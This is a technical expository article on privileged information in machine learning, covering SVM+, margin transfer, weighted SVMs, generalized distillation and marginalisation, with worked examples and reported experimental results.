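# Privileged information in machine learning: labels, segmentation masks and rewards available only during training

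## What a model has in training and lacks in deployment

In machine learning, privileged information is information about a training example that is available during training but not in deployment, when people use the finished model. For example, a hospital's archive may hold a pathologist's report for every old biopsy image, but a surgeon in the middle of an operation has only the new image. Similarly, a simulator contains the exact shape of the ground ahead of a legged robot, which the physical robot cannot measure directly. Training with privileged information can produce a better model, or an equally good model from fewer examples, but it can also give no gain.

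In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters using a collection of examples, to which people can add any information they have the time and equipment to record. In deployment, the model receives only ordinary inputs, and its parameters usually stay fixed.

In supervised learning, a model has labels, the correct answers, only during training. For example, a classifier of biopsy images learns from old images labeled "cancer" or "no cancer". A new image has no label, because the label is what the hospital wants to find out.

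In dense prediction, the model produces one output per pixel. Annotators draw a segmentation mask over each training photograph, labeling every pixel with the object or class it belongs to. A photograph of 640 by 480 pixels needs 307,200 labels. When deployed in a car, for example, the model receives camera frames and has to produce the masks itself.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding its behaviour. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) uses a robot approaching a docking station as a running example. The reward at each step is negative, and its size grows with the squared distance to the dock, the squared speed and the squared acceleration command. Suppose that cameras above the training dock measure the distance and speed. The robot then has an instrumented reward, meaning one that depends on sensors, people or checking programs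 set up for training. In a warehouse without those cameras, the robot still docks as it learned to, but it receives no reward, and nothing corrects it if the floor is more slippery than in training.

### Inputs, labels and what comes on top of them

Here x is the ordinary input, which the model receives in both training and deployment, y is the label, and z is the privileged information. The deployed predictor is a function h(x). A teacher is a model g(x, z) that also receives z, and the student is the model that does not. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, write x* instead of z. In their description, the method changes only the training data, from pairs (x, y) to triplets (x, z, y), and the goal is still to find the rule that makes the fewest errors on new x.

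Taken literally, the definition of privileged information also covers ordinary labels, because they are available in training but not in deployment. Labels are the simplest case. h(x) is itself a prediction of the label, so training only has to compare the two and reduce the difference. A pathologist's report is harder to use because the deployed classifier neither receives nor writes one, so someone has to design a way for the report to influence h(x).

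This is why most authors reserve the term for information beyond the label. Vapnik and Izmailov write that the teacher in the classical picture supplies only the outcome for each example, while their "intelligent teacher" adds explanations and comments. Often z is information that arrives too late for the prediction. A model that predicts before an operation how the patient will be three weeks after it can be trained on records that include complications during surgery and symptoms in the first weeks. *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from online shopping, where a click is strong evidence of a coming purchase but the shop must make its prediction before the click.

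The same annotation can be a label in one project and privileged information in another. A segmentation mask is a label if the deployed model must output masks, but it is privileged information if the model only has to name the animal in the picture. In *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information*, Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert (2014) used bounding boxes (rectangles around objects), attributes and image tags as privileged information to train classifiers that later received only the image.

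### Target, score or extra input

Training-only information can enter as a target, as a score or as an extra input to a helper model.

A target is the output the model should have produced. The training algorithm computes a loss, a number that grows with the distance between the model's output and the target, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Labels and masks are usually used as targets.

A score, such as the docking reward, rates an output that the model has already produced but does not specify a better one. In the policy-gradient methods that Lee derives, the algorithm makes an action more probable when the rewards that followed it were higher than expected and less probable when they were lower, with larger differences producing larger updates. The agent does not need the reward as an input, so the trained agent can still act when the cameras are switched off.

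Engineers give the extra input to a teacher model, which helps train a student model. They discard the teacher before deployment and keep the student. In *Learning to Track from Privileged Target Appearances* (2026), for example, a teacher and a student with the same architecture and capacity follow an object through a video. The teacher's only advantage is that it also receives exact image crops of the object from the current and future frames.

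The same document can fill any of these roles. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews how language models learn mathematics, where the training data often contain a worked solution to each problem. In supervised fine-tuning, the solution is a target that the model learns to imitate token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses only the final answer. A program checks the model's own attempt against that answer and returns a single score for hundreds of tokens. In on-policy self-distillation, a copy of the model receives the solution in its prompt and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point in the model's attempt. The copy's only advantage over the model is this extra information. Robert and Qader count over two hundred works on this last method, which is only a few years old.

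### Policies, critics and hidden states

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions from what it observes. Training often also uses a critic, a model that estimates future reward, to make the policy's updates less noisy. A robot trained in simulation doesn't need the critic to act, so engineers can give the critic any information in the simulator while limiting the policy to what the robot's real sensors can measure.

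The hidden state is the true situation of the environment, and partial observability means that the agent observes only part of it. Lee lists contact forces, exact velocities and the positions of objects among the variables that simulators expose but robots cannot measure directly. A policy with memory can infer some hidden quantities from past observations, such as a velocity from successive positions or the weight of a load from the way the arm responds, as long as the measurements carry that information and training has made use of it. For such a policy, x is the whole history of observations. A student cannot reproduce a teacher's choices that depend on quantities it cannot recover from this history, and the resulting loss in performance is called the imitation gap.

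### What part of the teacher can survive

Distillation means training a student model to match a teacher model's outputs. These are usually soft labels, the teacher's probabilities for each possible answer, such as "80% cancer" rather than just "cancer". A common measure of the mismatch is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. It is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible answers, where p is the teacher's distribution and q is the student's.

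The whole method depends on what part of g(x, z) can be reproduced by h(x), a function of x alone. Vapnik and Izmailov, as Provodin and colleagues restate them, require that the teacher's rule be more accurate than the best rule available to the student, and that knowledge of the teacher's rule can improve the student's. The teacher's accuracy can be checked by training a model with z, but it is much harder to establish whether the teacher's knowledge carries over to the student. In *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish the potential of z, which is the advantage of a model that keeps z in deployment, from the gain that a model without z realises.

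Information available only in training can be highly predictive without improving the deployed model. Suppose 100 patients have the same input x (the same age, symptoms and scan), but a laboratory test z, available only in training, divides them into two groups of fifty. Patients with z = 1 have a 90% chance of disease, and those with z = 0 have a 10% chance. A teacher that receives z predicts disease for the first group and health for the second, and is right for 90 of the 100 patients on average. The deployed model receives only x, so it cannot tell the two groups apart.

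The deployed predictor receives the same x a hundred times and so must give the same answer a hundred times. Since half of the patients are ill, the best probability it can give is 0.5, and either blanket verdict is right for only 50 of them. A larger network would not change this. Nor would a million more patients of the same kind, or a better teacher. Predicting z first and passing the guess to the teacher fails as well, because a guess at z from this x is a coin toss. (Even where x does carry some information about z, the detour can be a bad one: Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information*, observe that predicting a medical report from a biopsy image is probably harder than classifying the image.)

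Distillation runs into the same limit. The student's targets are 0.9 for half of the patients and 0.1 for the other half, and the single answer with the smallest average KL divergence from them is their mean, 0.5. Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, prove the general form of this for language models. Let ḡ(x) be the average of g(x, z) over the values that z can take, given x. Then

average KL(g(x, z) ‖ h(x)) = average KL(g(x, z) ‖ ḡ(x)) + average KL(ḡ(x) ‖ h(x)).

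The student appears only in the last term, which falls to zero when h(x) equals ḡ(x). The term before it measures variation that no student can reproduce. For the hundred patients it is about 0.37 (in natural logarithms), and longer training does not reduce it. A student that copied the teacher's confidence and answered 0.9 for everybody would do worse, with an average divergence from the teacher of about 0.88.

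Feng and colleagues also construct a case where the teacher solves every problem and the student gains nothing. The teacher receives the student's complete answer in advance and coordinates each step with a later token. Its guidance at each step, averaged over those later tokens, is exactly what the student would have done anyway. The student's chance of success stays at 1 in 2^(T−1) for an answer of T tokens, or 1 in 512 for ten. A teacher's success rate is therefore poor evidence of how much a student can learn from it. *PG-SFT* (2026), on fine-tuning language-model agents, cites earlier experiments in which stronger privileged features did not necessarily produce better students.

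### Missing information and slow learning

Suppose instead that z does not come from a laboratory but records a faint texture in the scan that a specialist can pick out. The patients then differ in x, though they look identical to a model that has trained on too few scans to find the texture among thousands of other patterns. There is a predictor h(x) that is right 90% of the time, and z can help training reach it sooner by marking the scans in which the texture occurs.

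Lopez-Paz and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind, which Provodin and colleagues later repeated with more data. The input x is a list of 50 random numbers, z is a fixed weighted sum of them, and y indicates whether z plus some noise is above zero. x therefore already contains all the information in z, and the hard part is finding the 50 weights. With 200 training examples, a model trained without z was right 87% of the time, while a student distilled from a teacher that had z was right 95% of the time. The student stayed at 95% as examples were added, while the plain model rose to 92% at 500 examples, 94% at 1,000 and 95% at 2,000. Using z in training therefore saved about 1,800 examples, which matters far more when each example is a patient than when it is a click.

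Learning theory gives a reason to expect that privileged information can reduce the number of training examples needed. In Vapnik and Izmailov's analysis, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n examples if some available rule separates the training data without error, but only in proportion to 1/√n if no such rule exists. A guarantee that requires 100,000 examples at the slower rate requires about 320 at the faster one. SVM+, an early algorithm for privileged information, uses that information, z, to identify the hard examples and so come closer to the faster rate. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) lists faster convergence among the field's aims, along with accuracy and robustness to noise.

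Privileged information z can speed up learning even when nobody could recover it from x for an individual example. Bokov and colleagues drew eight points from two overlapping clusters and used each point's cluster as z. Where the clusters overlap, a point's position does not reveal which one it came from. Yet knowing each point's cluster in training improved the estimate of where the clusters lie, and so the prediction of where new points would fall. The deployed model needs only the positions and widths of the clusters, which are the same for all points and which z helped to estimate.

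When training data is plentiful, privileged information helps the student less, but the teacher keeps the part of its lead that comes from information the student lacks. This is a plausible reading of what Provodin and colleagues found on four real data sets, three of which hold roughly 90,000 to 900,000 records. On the shopping data, where the privileged information z was clicks and additions to the cart, the teacher scored 73.2 on a ranking measure that runs from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect. A model trained without z scored 63.1, and the distilled student scored 62.9. On Korean health records, the teacher's accuracy was 73.1%, while the plain model and the student both reached 69.1%. Provodin and colleagues conclude that current methods fail to transfer knowledge from z. Their numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that there was hardly anything left to transfer on these data, because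 a customer's profile does not determine whether the customer will click. The teacher and student scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### From a richly measured setting to a poorly measured one

Transfer learning usually applies what a model learned on one task to another. With privileged information, the task can stay the same, but fewer measurements are available in deployment than in training. *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (Sharoni and Sabato, 2023) describes a classifier trained on samples examined with advanced scanning equipment and then used in the field, where only low-quality images are available. Lopez-Paz and colleagues connect this to transfer learning by treating the source task's inputs as privileged information for the target task when the two tasks share labels but have different kinds of input. If privileged information enters the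 deployed model's inputs or its test data, which is called leakage, the measured performance overstates what users will get.

The environment often changes too, as when a robot moves from a simulator to a real floor or a model trained at one hospital is used at another. The average ḡ(x) depends on how common each value of z is among cases with the same x, which can differ from place to place. In the earlier example of a hundred patients, where z is the laboratory test, suppose that 80 have z = 1 at the second hospital. The probability of disease given the test result is the same as before, so the teacher would need no change. But the best prediction without the test is now 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, while the deployed model still predicts 0.5. If the second hospital collects neither test results nor diagnoses, its staff have no data for correcting the model.

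## Privileged features that mark the hard examples

Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist presented learning using privileged information as a general framework in 2009. *SVM+* (Gavrilov, 2012) summarises one of their examples, in which a model must predict the outcome of a treatment after a year (y) from a patient's current symptoms (x). The records of past patients also show how their symptoms developed after three, six and nine months (z).

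A new patient has no such record, but the training algorithm can use z to help set how much weight each past patient gets. Suppose a patient recovers steadily for six months and then catches an unrelated infection. Nothing at the first consultation pointed to the bad outcome, and a rule adjusted to fit this patient will do worse on others. SVM+, which Vapnik introduced in 2006 and first tested with Vashist in 2009, uses z to estimate how hard each training example is.

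### Margin and slack

SVM+ extends the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier for two classes labeled y = +1 and y = −1. An SVM computes a score

f(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ + b

and predicts the class from the sign of the score. Here φ(x) is a list of features computed from the input, w holds one weight per feature, and ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. The constant b shifts the boundary between the classes, which lies where f(x) = 0.

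Many boundaries may separate the same training examples. The SVM picks the one with the widest margin, which is the strip between f(x) = −1 and f(x) = +1. The strip is 2/‖w‖ wide, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so a smaller ‖w‖ gives a wider margin. If the classes can be separated, training minimises ½‖w‖² subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every example i. This constraint keeps all examples on the correct side and out of the strip.

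If the classes overlap, no boundary meets the condition. The SVM then gives each example a slack variable ξ_i, the amount by which the example may fall short, and charges a price C for each unit of slack:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ_i, subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0.

For an example with y = +1, a score of 1.3 needs no slack. A score of 0.4 needs a slack of 0.6 because the example lies inside the margin, although the prediction is correct. The prediction is wrong whenever the slack exceeds 1, as with a score of −1.5, which needs a slack of 2.5.

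### Slack as a function of z

An ordinary SVM can set each slack value independently. SVM+ requires the slack to follow from the privileged information through a correcting function:

ξ_i = ⟨w*, φ*(z_i)⟩ + b*.

Substituting this into the SVM gives the SVM+ problem:

minimise ½(‖w‖² + γ‖w*‖²) + C Σ (⟨w*, φ*(z_i)⟩ + b*),

subject to y_i(⟨w, φ(x_i)⟩ + b) ≥ 1 − (⟨w*, φ*(z_i)⟩ + b*) and ⟨w*, φ*(z_i)⟩ + b* ≥ 0.

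Training fits the classifier (w and b) and the correcting function (w* and b*) at the same time. The constant γ limits how strongly the slack may vary with z. A small γ leaves the correcting function almost unconstrained, and if φ* is flexible enough, SVM+ can return the ordinary SVM's solution. Gavrilov describes this as rejecting the privileged information. By Gavrilov's count, the user must also choose four settings in advance instead of two.

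After training, the user keeps w and b and discards the correcting function. It would not help in deployment even if z were available, because slack measures how far a score falls short of the correct label, and a new example has no label yet.

Vapnik and Vashist tried the method on 10-by-10-pixel images of handwritten digits, training a classifier to tell 5s from 8s. The privileged information was an independent expert's poetic description of each digit, converted into 21 numbers for qualities such as "two-part-ness" (0 to 5), tilting to the right (0 to 3) and aggressiveness (0 to 2). With 100 training images and no feature maps, an ordinary SVM would have to determine 100 pixel weights, a bias b and 100 slack values, or 201 numbers in all. SVM+ would replace the slack values with 21 weights and a second bias b*, reducing the total to 123.

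### Why known slack speeds up learning

An SVM with slack always has more numbers to estimate than examples, even though most slack values turn out to be zero. Vapnik and Izmailov suspect that having to estimate so many numbers is why SVMs learn slowly when the classes overlap.

The supporting argument uses an imaginary teacher who knows how much slack, ξ_i⁰, the best available rule needs on each training example. Training then minimises ‖w‖² subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 − ξ_i⁰, where every right-hand side is known. The best rule meets all these conditions by construction, without further slack, so the problem is separable in this adjusted sense even though the classes still overlap.

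The error bound for this "Oracle SVM" exceeds the best rule's error by a term of order h/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of examples and h is the VC dimension of the set of rules (the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way). Without the oracle, the term is of order √(h/n).

With n = 10,000, and ignoring h and all other constants, 1/√n is 0.01 and 1/n is 0.0001. If the best rule is wrong in 5% of cases, the two guarantees are error rates of at most 6% and 5.01%. Knowing the slack helps the learner approach the best rule with fewer examples, but it does not reduce that rule's 5% error.

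Real teachers do not know the slack, so SVM+ must learn the correcting function from the same n examples. The guarantee then also depends on how fast the learned function approaches the best one in its class. Vapnik and Izmailov note that in standard situations this adds a term of order √(h*/n), where h* is the VC dimension of the correcting functions. The bound therefore has the slow rate again, but with h* in place of h.

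This can still be a large gain. If h = 100, h* = 4 and n = 10,000, the ordinary term √(h/n) is 0.1, again ignoring constants. With privileged information, the slow term is √(4/10,000) = 0.02 and the fast term is 104/10,000, or about 0.01, for a total of about 0.03. For this to work, some simple function of z must come close to the true slack, and the set of correcting functions must be small. Reaching the full 1/n rate also requires a z for which the correcting function converges unusually fast. Vapnik and Izmailov offer only a "guess" that a really intelligent teacher can supply one.

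### Easy and hard images

Sharmanska and colleagues tested whether attributes, bounding boxes and text could mark images as easy or hard. They compared an ordinary SVM with SVM+ and their own method, Margin Transfer. Margin Transfer first trains an SVM on z alone and records how far each training example lies on the correct side of the boundary. It then trains the image classifier to reach that distance on each example, or 0.1 if the distance is smaller, instead of the usual margin of 1. An image that was hard to classify from its attributes therefore gets a small target margin.

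In the first test, the classifiers distinguished pairs of animals, with 100 training images per animal and 85 attributes, such as colour and body parts, as z. SVM+ beat the ordinary SVM on 27 of the 45 pairs and Margin Transfer beat it on 32, mostly by a percentage point or less. In the test with bounding boxes, z was image features from only the inside of the box. SVM+ was better for 14 of 17 kinds of snake, and accuracy at recognising rugby balls rose from 76.1% to 82.9%. Using text descriptions as z did not help.

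The table gives the classifiers' accuracy, in percent, at choosing among all the classes in a data set. The last column is for an SVM that receives z itself, which would not be available to a deployed model.

| Data set | Privileged information | SVM | Margin Transfer | SVM+ | SVM on z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (10 classes) | attributes | 45.4 | 46.4 | 42.1 | 56.2 |
| Snakes (17 classes) | bounding boxes | 30.4 | 31.6 | 31.1 | 31.8 |
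| Sports balls (6 classes) | bounding boxes | 51.8 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 49.5 |
| Photographs from Israel (3 groups) | text | 60.2 | 60.7 | 60.1 | 76.4 |
| Shop products (4 classes) | text | 76.5 | 76.5 | 72.7 | 97.0 |

The accuracy of classification from z alone was a poor guide to how much z helped SVM+. Classification from product descriptions was 97% accurate, yet SVM+ did worse with them than with no privileged information. The bounding boxes of balls were less informative than the whole images, yet SVM+ gained a point with them. Sharmanska and colleagues explain this with the extreme case in which z is the label itself. Classification from z would then be perfect, but z would add nothing to the training data. The product descriptions come close to this case because they make nearly every example easy, so they do not show which images are hard.

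Direct judgments of difficulty gave mixed results too. Sharmanska and colleagues asked online workers to sort images of eight animals from easiest to hardest, then used the scores in Margin Transfer. It was more accurate than an ordinary SVM on 18 of the 28 pairs of animals and less accurate on 10. The workers found an image hard when the animal was small, partly hidden or shown with people, but these may not be the features that make an image hard for an SVM to classify.

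### Privileged features as example weights

A much older way to treat training examples differently is to give each one a weight. A weighted SVM replaces the single price C with a separate price c_i for each example:

minimise ½‖w‖² + Σ c_i ξ_i, subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0.

Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2013), in *Learning Using Privileged Information: SVM+ and Weighted SVM*, proved that for every SVM+ solution there are weights with which a weighted SVM finds the same classifier, apart from a possible ambiguity in b. They repeated the digit experiment with 5s and 8s over 100 runs, and the two classifiers were identical once b was the same. Thus 100 weights, one per training image, could express whatever the poetic descriptions contributed. But the proof takes these weights from a finished SVM+ solution, so it does not show how to find good weights without z.

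The reverse does not hold, because SVM+ can produce only some patterns of weights. At the SVM+ solution, the equivalent weights average C and satisfy

Σ (c_i − C) ξ_i = γ‖w*‖².

The right-hand side cannot be negative, so on the whole the weights cannot be lower where the slack is high. SVM+ puts at least as much weight on hard examples as an ordinary SVM does.

Lapin and colleagues give an example with three points on a line. The points at 1 and 3 belong to class +1, and the point at 2 belongs to class −1. With weights of 4, 6 and 2 on the points at 1, 2 and 3, the weighted SVM finds f(x) = 3 − 2x. This rule classifies the first two points correctly but misclassifies the point at 3, which needs a slack of 4. The average slack is 4/3, but the weighted average is only 2 × 4/12 = 2/3, because the hard point has the lowest weight. SVM+ cannot reach this rule with any privileged features or settings.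 If the third point is a labeling error, this rule may well be the one the user wants.

This result conflicts with the interpretation of Sharmanska and colleagues, who write that SVM+ concentrates on easy examples and more or less ignores hard ones. In their illustration, a predicted slack of 10 turns the condition y f(x) ≥ 1 into y f(x) ≥ −9, which almost any rule satisfies. The comparison is fair for an SVM that allows no slack, but an ordinary SVM can also allow a slack of 10, with a penalty of C per unit. The penalty on w* in SVM+ discourages giving hard examples much more slack than the rest, so SVM+ emphasises hard examples more than an ordinary SVM does. Margin Transfer does play them down, which may be one reason why the two methods succeed on different data sets.

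Weights can also come from sources other than privileged features. Lapin and colleagues had three people judge how clearly each of the 100 training digits was a 5 or an 8, with 16 judgments per digit. Weights based on these judgments helped when the training set was small, but the benefit faded as the set grew. On a collection of spam and ordinary emails, they learned the weights from a separate validation set, without using privileged features. This improved results about as much as doubling the training data.

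### Replacing z with random numbers

SVM+ may beat an ordinary SVM for reasons other than the privileged information. Serra-Toro, Traver and Pla (2014) raise this doubt in the subtitle of *Exploring some practical issues of SVM+*: "Is really privileged information that helps?" To separate the possible causes, an experimenter can run a control that replaces each z_i with random numbers, tune SVM+ as carefully as before, and compare the result with both the ordinary SVM and SVM+ with the real z.

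Random features could produce a gain. The result of Lapin and colleagues implies that they act as a set of example weights, and some arbitrary weightings will happen to suit the data. SVM+ also has more settings to tune than the ordinary SVM, so a search has more chances to find a weighting that does well on the validation set. The search can also choose a flexible φ* and a small γ, which bring SVM+ close to the ordinary SVM and limit the harm from useless features. The gain due to the content of z is therefore the difference in performance between real and random features. Sharmanska and colleagues compare only against the ordinary SVM, so their small gains on the animal pairs could partly come from the extra freedom in weighting and tuning.

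### When rich privileged information weakens the guarantee

The learning-rate argument favours simple correcting functions, but privileged information is often more detailed than the ordinary input, as when the training images come from a better scanner. Sharoni and Sabato examined how detailed it can be while the guarantee still holds. They studied privileged empirical risk minimisation (privileged ERM), which replaces slack with a yes-or-no choice. A function of z selects which training examples to ignore, and a classifier h(x) handles the rest. Training minimises the pair's total loss, which counts 1 for each example that the function ignores or the classifier gets wrong. For example, z could identify careless annotators, so that the function ignores the examples they labelled.

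Ordinary ERM picks the classifier with the fewest training errors. Its error count is never higher than the total penalty in privileged ERM, because privileged ERM penalizes each ignored example as much as an error. Privileged ERM can therefore have a better guarantee only if the remaining terms in its guarantee, which shrink as examples are added, are smaller.

Sharoni and Sabato proved that this requires h* to be at most about 2.25 times h, where h* is now the VC dimension of the functions that decide what to ignore. Meeting this condition is not sufficient. They also corrected Pechyony and Vapnik's 2010 claim that the VC dimension of the combined problem is the sum of h and h*. In their counterexample, each set of functions has a VC dimension of 1, but the combination has a VC dimension of 3.

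The limit applies to guarantees that must hold for every data distribution, so rich privileged information may still help on a particular problem. It also applies to a loss that counts errors, whereas an SVM's loss grows the further an example lies on the wrong side of the boundary. One extreme outlier can therefore move an SVM's boundary far, and Sharoni and Sabato suggest that privileged information identifying outliers could help SVMs even when h* is large.

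### Estimating the value of z before training

Each of these guarantees applies to only one algorithm. Bokov and colleagues proposed a measure that does not depend on the choice of algorithm. It estimates the potential of z, which is the advantage of keeping z in deployment. The realization is the part of that advantage that the deployed model retains. It depends on a deployment map T, which turns each rule g(x, z) into a rule that needs only x. For SVM+, T drops the correcting function. Another choice of T averages g(x, z) over the values of z that are likely given x. For the hundred patients with identical inputs, the laboratory test has large potential but zero realization.

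The measure comes from PAC-Bayesian theory, which works with a probability distribution over rules instead of a single rule. The distribution starts as a prior, fixed before the training data arrive. Training then multiplies the prior weight of each rule by e^(−λr), where r is the rule's average training loss and the constant λ sets how strongly the data count. The average of e^(−λr) over the prior is the partition function Z (unrelated to the privileged information z). It is large when the prior gives a lot of weight to rules that fit the data. Z* is the corresponding average for rules that also receive z. The log-partition gap is

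ΔZ = log Z* − log Z.

For example, suppose λ = 10 and the prior gives equal weight to two rules with training losses of 0.1 and 0.5. Then Z = ½(e^(−1) + e^(−5)) ≈ 0.187. If access to z reduces the first loss to 0 and leaves the second unchanged, Z* = ½(1 + e^(−5)) ≈ 0.503, and ΔZ ≈ 0.99. The calculation needs only the prior and the training losses, so it can be done before training a model, although the averages are hard to compute for large models.

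Bokov and colleagues prove that ΔZ is positive exactly when the upper bound on true error is lower for the model that always has z than for the model that never has it. This requires z to reduce the average training loss by more than the added complexity raises the bound. A positive ΔZ does not prove that the model with z has a lower true error, because the model with the lower upper bound can still have the higher error. Proving a lower true error requires a stricter test, in which the upper bound for the model with z falls below a lower bound for the model without it.

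We also can't infer anything about the deployed model from a positive ΔZ, since that model no longer has z. The deployed model has a better upper bound than one trained without z if ΔZ exceeds λ times the increase in average training loss when T removes z. This condition again compares only the bounds.

The first experiment used eight points from two overlapping clusters, with each point's cluster as z. Bokov and colleagues varied the overlap and averaged over 14 data sets at each setting. ΔZ had a correlation of 0.911 with the improvement in predicting new points. But this experiment could not test whether the sign of ΔZ is informative. The model with z is scored on the joint probability density of a point and its cluster, which can never exceed the density of the point alone. Z* therefore cannot exceed Z, so ΔZ cannot be positive, even where knowing the clusters helps.

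In the second experiment, z marked the hard examples directly. The task was to classify points as inside or outside a circle, using 50 training points, with some wrong labels near the boundary. The privileged information z was a noisy measurement of how close each point lay to the boundary, and the model with z relied less on the labels of points near it. Bokov and colleagues then made the measurement progressively noisier. ΔZ and the gain in accuracy on correctly labeled test points shrank together toward zero as z became useless.

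Both experiments used unbounded losses, which the theorems do not cover, so ΔZ served only as an indicator. The deployment map T also left the fitted parameters unchanged in both experiments. The results therefore support using ΔZ to compare better and worse versions of the same privileged information, but they do not test it when T discards part of what the model learned from z.

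## Teachers, soft labels and averaging

SVM+ uses z to set the slack of each training example and never builds a classifier that takes z as an input. Most neural network methods do build such a classifier, a teacher g(x, z), and must then turn it into a predictor h(x) that works without z. In distillation, a student learns to match the teacher's predictions. In marginalisation, the deployed model averages the teacher's predictions over the values z could take.

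With unlimited data and a flexible enough student, both methods give the same result, because the student that best matches the teacher is the average ḡ(x). An ordinary classifier trained only on x and y also approaches this average if the teacher's probabilities are correct. Any advantage from z must therefore come from a limit on training, such as too few examples or a network that memorises wrong labels.

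### Training on softened predictions

Generalized distillation, which Lopez-Paz and colleagues introduced in 2015, begins by training a teacher on z and the labels. In their version the teacher does not see x. It outputs one raw score per class, and the softmax function σ turns the scores a into probabilities:

σ(a)_k = e^(a_k) / Σ_j e^(a_j).

Training minimises the average cross-entropy between the labels and these probabilities, plus a penalty on complex functions. Cross-entropy is ℓ(p, q) = −Σ_k p_k log q_k, where p is the target and q the prediction. For an ordinary label, p_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the teacher's loss on example i is ℓ(y_i, σ(f_t(z_i))).

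The next step computes a soft label for each example,

s_i = σ(f_t(z_i)/T),

where the temperature T controls how soft it is. Suppose the teacher's scores for "cancer", "inflammation" and "healthy" are 4, 2 and 0. At T = 1 the soft label is (0.867, 0.117, 0.016). At T = 2 it is (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), which keeps the order but gives more weight to the less likely answers.

Finally, the student f_s, which sees only x, minimises the average of

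(1 − λ) ℓ(y_i, σ(f_s(x_i))) + λ ℓ(s_i, σ(f_s(x_i))).

The imitation parameter λ ranges from 0 (teacher ignored) to 1 (labels ignored). The sum of the two terms is equivalent to one cross-entropy with the mixed target (1 − λ)y_i + λs_i. If the label is "cancer", λ = 0.5 and T = 2, the student's target is (0.833, 0.122, 0.045).

Lopez-Paz and colleagues argue that students learn faster from soft labels because each one gives a number for every class, while an ordinary label only names the right class. In their analysis, with n examples, the gap between student and teacher shrinks in proportion to 1/n^α, and the teacher helps if α is greater than ½. They assume this faster rate rather than prove it, and Provodin and colleagues object that the assumption is hard to satisfy in general.

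Softmax and temperature don't apply when the output is a quantity instead of a class. For such problems, Asif, Dawood and Minhas (2018), in *A Generalized Meta-loss function for regression and classification using privileged information*, replace λ with a separate weight for each example, e^(−Tℓ_i), where ℓ_i is the teacher's loss on that example. With T = 1, a teacher loss of 0.1 gives the teacher's prediction a weight of 0.90, and a loss of 3 gives it 0.05. The label gets the remaining weight. They use this method to predict how strongly two proteins bind from their amino-acid sequences, with the proteins' three-dimensional structures as z, and report better results than the best earlier predictor. A drawback is that a teacher that correctly disagrees with a wrong label has a high loss, so the student follows the label.

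### Where distillation helped, and for how long

Lopez-Paz and colleagues ran four simulations with 200 training examples, including the one in which z was a weighted sum of 50 random numbers. In another, only three of the 50 numbers determined the label, and z consisted of those three. The plain model was right 89% of the time and the student 97%. In effect, the student had learned from the teacher's predictions which numbers to ignore.

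In a third simulation, the positions of the three relevant numbers varied between examples, as an object's position varies between photographs. The teacher, which received the right three numbers, reached 96% accuracy, but the plain model reached 55% and the student 56%. Both were linear classifiers, which have one fixed weight per position and cannot adapt when the relevant positions change. In the last simulation, x was a noisy copy of z. The teacher reached 90%, the plain model 68% and the student 70%, a difference within the variation between runs. All four teachers were at least 90% accurate, but only two clearly helped their students.

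Even those two gains depend on having little data. The lead with the weighted sum had disappeared at 2,000 examples. With the three relevant numbers as z, Provodin and colleagues found a lead of 0.96 to 0.84 at 200 examples but none at 5,000.

They also repeated a test on handwritten digits, in which the teacher received 28 by 28 pixel images and the student received the same images reduced to 7 by 7. Lopez-Paz and colleagues had reported a clear gain from distillation with 300 or 500 training images, but they had stopped training after 50 epochs (passes through the training data). In the repeat, the gain appeared at about 50 epochs and disappeared when all the models trained for longer. Distillation did not save computation either, because the teacher had to train for 50 epochs first.

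Another experiment involved predicting the forces in the joints of a robot arm. The student appeared to match its teacher at high temperatures, but Provodin and colleagues found that the code divided the teacher's finished predictions by the temperature T, so higher temperatures pushed the student's targets toward zero. The student did best when they replaced the teacher with a constant zero, so the improvement did not come from z.

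A teacher with access to z can also label examples that nobody has labeled, which gives the student far more examples to learn from. Lopez-Paz and colleagues provided labels for only 300 of 50,000 small photographs. The teacher saw clean photographs and the student saw noisy ones. Distillation on the 300 labeled examples did not help, but the student improved substantially when the teacher also supplied soft labels for the rest.

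### Averaging over the missing information

Marginalisation defines the deployed model as

h(x) = Σ_z p(z | x) g(x, z),

where p(z | x) is the probability of each value of z given the ordinary input. For the hundred identical patients, whose chance of disease was 0.9 or 0.1 depending on the laboratory test, the average is 0.5. In practice nobody knows p(z | x), and learning it can be harder than the original task, as with the pathologist's report.

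A common shortcut is to assume that z does not depend on x. The deployed model then averages g(x, z) over values of z drawn at random from the training set, often a thousand or more for each prediction. This is slow, and the assumption can be badly wrong. For example, g might be 0.9 for a patient with a cough and a positive laboratory test, and 0.1 for one with a cough and a negative test. If half of all patients test positive but 80% of those with a cough do, the shortcut gives 0.5 for a patient with a cough, while the correct average is 0.74.

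Collier, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer and Marginalize*, propose a cheaper approximation called TRAM. It is a single network with a shared feature extractor φ, which turns x into a list of features, and two output heads. The privileged head a predicts the label from φ(x) and z, and the ordinary head b predicts it from φ(x) alone. Training minimises

ℓ(y, a(φ(x), z)) + ℓ(y, b(stop(φ(x)))).

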